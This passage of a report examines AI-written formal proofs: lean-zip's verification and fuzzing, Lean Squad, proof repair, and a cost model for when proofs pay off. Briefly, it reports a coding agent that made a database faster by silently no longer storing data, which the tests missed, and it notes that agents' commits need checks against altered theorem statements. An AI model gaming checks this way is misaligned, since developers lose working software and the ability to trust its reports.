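    (small : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

For any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original. Claude chose the size limit itself. The limit ensures that the step counter Claude used in the proof is large enough. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it.

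The theorem is useful but limited. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, so tests must show that the output is in zlib's format and smaller than the input. The theorem also applies only to data that `compress` produced, but an attacker would supply a file made some other way.

Kiran Gopinathan, who blogs as kirancodes, tested this in April 2026. He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know that the code was verified, then had it attack the program. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with 105 million executions in total, and found two bugs outside the proofs:

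- **The archive parser.** This part of lean-zip reads ZIP headers, and nobody had proved anything about it. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.
- **Lean's runtime.** To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. If a header gave n as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program could then write far more than 23 bytes into that space.

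The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but the theorem probably contributed little to this result. Lean manages memory automatically and prevents ordinary code from reading outside an array, so unverified Lean code should rarely have such errors either.

The proof has been more valuable for making the program faster. Agents repeatedly changed the code, and Lean rechecked the proof each time. Lorica reports that lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust library. Other libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory. Lorica contrasts this with an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, which the tests didn't catch. A theorem that stored data can be read back would have blocked that change. The lean-zip theorem doesn't limit speed, memory use or compressed size, so someone still has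 to measure them.

Amazon had already optimised code and proved it correct without using a language model. *Isabelle/HOL* describes how John Harrison verified a faster algorithm for digital signatures, which improved their performance on one Amazon chip by up to 94%. Agents now make this practical for much more unusual code. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026), agents wrote 1,053 lines of assembly for a children's counting game, and one Lean theorem covers every byte the program prints. For Verified Garbage (2026), a cryptography library, models wrote assembly for six processor architectures, with proofs that each routine is correct and that its running time doesn't reveal secret data. Its developers call the library experimental.

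De Moura has an interest in lean-zip's success. He created Lean and works at AWS, which has given the Lean FRO its largest donation, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. But the code and proofs are public, and Gopinathan made a real attempt to break them.

### Lean Squad

GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, tried to automate nearly all the human work. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow in which agents study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems in Lean. On three real codebases, the workflow produced over 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot.

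The bugs are more convincing than the theorems, because a developer can reproduce each bug in the autopilot itself, while the theorems are about Lean models of the code. A project like Lean Squad needs to compare its models with the real code, much as the CPython project compared each Lean copy with real Python, before its theorem count is much evidence that the code is correct.

When agents choose the specifications, they also decide which properties go unchecked. A team could use a workflow like this to search for bugs with little risk, but it would need someone who knows drones to decide which properties make an autopilot safe.

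### Repairing proofs after a change

A proof can stop working even when the program hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes one such case. Ochem, the product chief of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, returned to memory-copying routines that he had proved seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest prover used different heuristics and could no longer verify it. Ochem expected the repair to take him several days, but an AI agent did it in about an hour with a few high-level hints.

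He then had the agent make the proof easier to check, which cut the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120. This mattered because most of the session was spent running the prover, not the model. If ten checks in a row timed out, the agent would wait 100 minutes under the old limit and 20 under the new one.

This was a favourable case because the contracts already stated what the code should do, and the old assertions recorded much of why it was correct. An agent repairing code without them would have to reconstruct that reasoning.

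More often, proofs need repair because the program has changed. Proof engineers have traditionally organised proofs so that a small change breaks as little as possible. In *We have proof automation now* (2026), Langley, a programmer who wrote a Zstandard decompressor in Lean as a personal experiment, suggests that models could make much of this work unnecessary, because an untidy proof hardly matters if the theorem's statement is right, the checker can process the proof, and a model can replace it.

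Con-leche gives some evidence of what maintenance involves. Lean's developers are simplifying the official kernel, so Breitner has to make the same changes in con-leche and patch its consistency proof. Ali Saidi, a vice president at AWS, has committed Amazon to similar upkeep for the Nitro Isolation Engine as it gains features. Untidy proofs also cause problems. De Moura warns that Lean's extra kernels can't handle the largest new developments, one of which exceeds 50 million lines, until they can recheck only the parts that changed.

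### What engineers now spend their time on

When Milnes verified his textbook algorithms with AI, reviewing the code and proofs became the bottleneck. A developer quoted in zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* has largely stopped reviewing them. Agents send him new Lean theorems and reworked proofs, and he merges them from his phone when the automatic checks pass. He merges 200 to 600 commits a day, which at the upper rate is one every 48 seconds over an eight-hour day.

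That is reasonable for a commit that only changes a proof, as long as the checks reject escape hatches and altered theorem statements. It isn't reasonable for a commit that adds a theorem other people will rely on, because somebody has to decide whether the theorem is worth proving. A team can separate the two kinds of commit by keeping specifications in files that agents can't edit without approval.

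Reviewers of a specification need to understand the business as well as the logic. Lorica suggests two rules for a payment system: money can't disappear during a transfer, and no transaction can charge a customer twice. Both are easy to read, but a system that refused every payment would satisfy them, so an engineer has to notice that the specification also needs a rule requiring valid payments to go through.

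In published trials such as Philipp's SPARK modules and the F* version of TLS, model usage cost so little that the expert's time probably cost more. A company without such an expert can still start with bug-finding, as Lorica recommends, because its developers can judge a bug report without reading a proof. For a first proof, AI Engineer's notes recommend choosing a piece of critical code and one property that the team can explain.

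## Whether verification will become normal for AI-written software

Most of the companies that have used AI-written proofs had either unusually critical code or engineers who already knew formal methods. For verification to become normal, teams with neither would have to use it as routinely as they now use tests. One argument that they will is that models now write the proofs, which used to be the most expensive part of verification.

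### What proof used to cost

seL4 is the best-documented example. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, break down the work behind its 8,700 lines of C:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| Proof tools, libraries and research | 9 |
| The proof of seL4 itself | 11 |

The proof took 33 times as long as the abstract specification. This ratio slightly understates the work that went into the specification, because the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes to it.

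The seL4 team expected a second kernel of this kind to need 8 person-years, including 6 for proof, which is about twice the standard estimate for a kernel with no assurance. Excluding one-off tools, seL4 cost less than $400 per line, according to *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). The team, Trustworthy Systems, compares this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high level of security certification. These are the developers' own comparisons, but they suggest that proof was already competitive for software that needed certification, although it was far too expensive for anything else.

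### Kleppmann, de Moura and ARIA

In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. If AI made proofs cheap, preventing the bugs would cost less than leaving them in. He also argued that AI increases the need for proof, because he would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. He suspects that culture will soon limit adoption more than technology does.

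De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026) begins with the failure of code review. Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL library that exposed millions of users' private data, survived two years of review, and models now produce code much faster than people can read it. He wants to rebuild the critical software stack with proofs, layer by layer: cryptography, core libraries, storage engines such as SQLite, parsers, protocols and compilers. The results would be open source, so anyone could reuse them. Components that each pass their tests may still fail together, but proofs against a shared specification still hold when the components are combined. He treats only the timing of the verified stack as uncertain.

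The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding some of this work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Ammann directs and MATS puts at about £60 million. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind mathematically verified "gatekeepers". The revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann 2026), considers that agreement less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme also moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building proof tools, because general models had improved faster than expected. The programme aims to scale up proofs. If it succeeds, Ammann expects that people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme studies how to help people audit them.

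The premise about cost has held up well. Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries would once have taken years of expert effort. The premise about review is weaker, because somebody still has to read the specification. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that at the speed AI works, only machine checking makes the output usable, but it also concedes that AI hasn't by itself made proofs easier to trust.

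### Most software has no agreed specification

A kernel has a fixed list of operations, but the owners of a shopping site invent its rules as they go, and many of those rules exist only in the code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that AI can help people write down what they want, but they still need to know what that is. Sometimes even the programming language lacks a definition. COBOL, which still runs much of finance and government, differs from vendor to vendor, and one attempt to formalise it in the 1990s covered 40% of the language, by its authors' account.

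De Moura replies that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification. For `Largest`, this program could sort the array and return the last element. A model would then write a fast version and prove that it always returns the same result. This works whenever somebody can write the simple version, but it doesn't help if nobody has decided what the right answer is.

The other reply is to prove only properties that every program should have, such as never crashing. That needs almost no specification, but it concedes much of the objection.

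### Teams that skip tests may skip specifications too

Writing specifications takes more skill than writing tests, so a team that doesn't write tests is unlikely to write specifications. Kleppmann's own point that users, rather than developers, bear most of the cost of bugs also stays true however cheap proofs become. Everyone who uses an open-source library would benefit from a verified version, but its maintainers would do most of the work. Even finished verified software may not attract users. miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS developed over ten years, is not widely used, partly because programs written for OpenSSL would have to be rewritten to use it.

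Coding agents could write specifications without being asked. *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* (2025), a response to Kleppmann, objects that reviewing one is useless unless the reviewer knows enough about the proof system to find its holes. AI can also help reviewers who lack that knowledge. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), Donaldson describes using AI to complete a sizeable Lean proof with no previous experience of Lean, but he had worked on formal methods for twelve years, so he already knew what to look for. He expects AI to produce many people who know enough to be effective and fewer with deep expertise.

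### Programs change, and proofs have to follow

In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that constant modification "sounds the death knell for verification", because a changed program might be as hard to verify as the original. Experience with the verified seL4 kernel partly supports their argument. One new system call took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another change affected under 5% of the code but broke basic invariants, and re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

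Donaldson thinks the 1979 argument would be much weaker if models could keep proofs up to date with code. He also suggests having agents repair proofs that break because a solver behaves differently, a problem that has delayed deployments of AWS's verified authorisation engine. AdaCore's one-hour repair supports his view. But when the requirements change, the theorem changes too, and a person has to decide whether the new theorem is right. Nobody appears to have published the cost of maintaining AI-written proofs through several years of new features.

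Size may be a problem as well. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* assumes that proof effort grows with the square of code size:

```
person-years without AI = 20 × (lines of code / 10,000)²
```

That gives 2,000 person-years for 100,000 lines, or 200 with a tenfold speed-up from AI, the top of the range it considered most plausible for the next few years. This already looks much too pessimistic. For the 45,000 lines of C in the F* team's TLS code, the formula gives 405 person-years, but the work took about two weeks. The agents had the advantage of writing new code designed for proof, but that can't explain such a large gap. The square law may also largely reflect seL4, whose parts depend on each other unusually heavily. Modules with stable interfaces should scale better.

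### Interfaces, physical systems and neural networks

Philipp notes that no proof obligation expresses whether his messaging client's interface is smooth or looks acceptable. Physical systems pose a different problem, because a proof about a power grid needs a mathematical model of the grid, and that model may be wrong.

Ammann's programme aims to extend proof to some of these systems. One method is to train a neural network to find a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. One example is a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles into a stable state, much like the `decreases` measure for a loop. Another method is to let an unverified controller run the system, with a monitor and a backup controller that can take over, and to prove how the three behave together.

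Software that runs neural networks can be easier to specify than it sounds. Donaldson's Keystone project aims to verify the software that serves language models. A model's next token is a precise function of its weights and the preceding text, so the specification requires the heavily optimised server to compute that function. Such a proof would not show whether the model's answer is true or safe.

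### Better testing may be enough

Donaldson moved from formal methods to fuzzing because fuzzing worked on programs with millions of lines and found bugs that developers fixed. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) observes that developers have stuck with review and testing as the cost-effective way to gain assurance. AI makes review and testing cheaper too. With help from Claude Mythos and other models, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security flaws in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

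Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* treats this as a reason for alarm, since attackers can use the same models and need only one bug. Galois sells formal methods, and the figure can also be read more hopefully, because if defenders remove bugs faster than developers add them, attackers will find fewer each year. Later bug counts from the same code would help show which reading is right. The case for proof is still good for code that attackers can reach, because the proofs about the 123 libraries exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. For most other code, the case depends on how much harm the remaining bugs do.

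### A break-even calculation

Proof is worth buying if

```
specification + proof + upkeep  <  years × yearly loss × share prevented
```

The yearly loss is the expected cost of the defects that ordinary testing leaves behind, and the share prevented is the part of that loss the specification covers. Take a module of 5,000 lines that will be in use for five years, and an expert who costs $5,000 a week. The figures below are assumptions, not measurements:

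| Cost | By hand | With models | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | $30,000 | $30,000 | Six weeks of the expert's time |
| Proof | $860,000 | $20,000 | By hand, the rate expected for a second seL4; with models, two weeks and $10,000 of usage |
| Upkeep | $750,000 | $50,000 | By hand, about 17% of the proof cost a year; with models, two weeks a year |
| Total | $1,640,000 | $100,000 | |

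If proof prevents half the loss, it pays by hand only when defects cost more than $656,000 a year. With models, the threshold is $40,000. Applying the same costs to four kinds of software, with invented but plausible losses, gives:

| Software | Yearly loss | Share prevented | Saved in five years | Worth proving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used security library | $1,000,000 | 70% | $3,500,000 | Yes, even by hand |
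| One company's payment module | $100,000 | 60% | $300,000 | Yes, with models |
| Website interface | $20,000 | 10% | $10,000 | No |
| Internal reporting tool | $5,000 | 30% | $7,500 | No |

The yearly loss matters most because it varies by a factor of 200 between these examples. The price of the proof now matters little, since even free proofs would lower the threshold only from $40,000 to $32,000. Further progress in proving therefore won't by itself make the reporting tool worth verifying. Cheaper specifications and upkeep would lower the threshold more.

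If the payment module's rules changed so often that upkeep cost $50,000 a year, the total cost would reach $300,000 and the company would only break even. If better testing removed three quarters of the remaining loss, proof would cost $100,000 but save only $75,000.

Who bears the loss matters as much as its size. If the security library's maintainers bear 1% of the loss, a proof saves them $35,000, so they have no financial reason to spend $100,000 on it, even though their users would save millions. Someone else has to pay for the proof, such as a large user, a foundation or a government programme like ARIA's.

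### The forms it is likely to take

Verified libraries are the most promising route, because one specification serves every user and most developers never have to read it. The experience of miTLS suggests that a verified library should be a drop-in replacement for an existing one. Models can help by rewriting verified code to fit an established interface.

Proofs of memory safety should also spread early. Memory errors account for 70% of security vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, and memory safety means nearly the same thing for every program. The main alternative is Rust, whose compiler already prevents most memory errors in new code. Proof is therefore most useful for existing C code and for the parts of Rust programs marked `unsafe`.

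For a company, it makes more sense to prove the few modules that handle payments, permissions or keys, and test the rest. Building a formal model can be worthwhile even before a full proof exists because, as Tolmach and Klaus point out, the model can serve as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests.

Ordinary developers are most likely to encounter verification as a check in the build. *Neuro-Formal Verification* proposes that a developer write an assertion in a familiar language and press a button to check whether it always holds. The answer would come with a proof over formal models of the program and its environment, but no end-to-end guarantee that those models are right. This offers weaker assurance than Dafny but requires much less of the developer.

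### What would show that the default is shifting

Announcements are poor evidence that verification will become normal, because they show what companies hope to sell. Fonseca lists several recent ones, including one about &Truth, a start-up that plans to prove AI-generated software correct in Lean. Counts of theorems are no better, since a model can produce thousands that nobody needs.

A better measure would be the share of new, ordinary business software in which a failed proof blocks a release. It should include only software whose team has no formal methods specialist and whose proofs are still there after a year of new features. Verification hasn't become normal if teams delete a specification whenever it delays a release, even if models can write the proofs easily.
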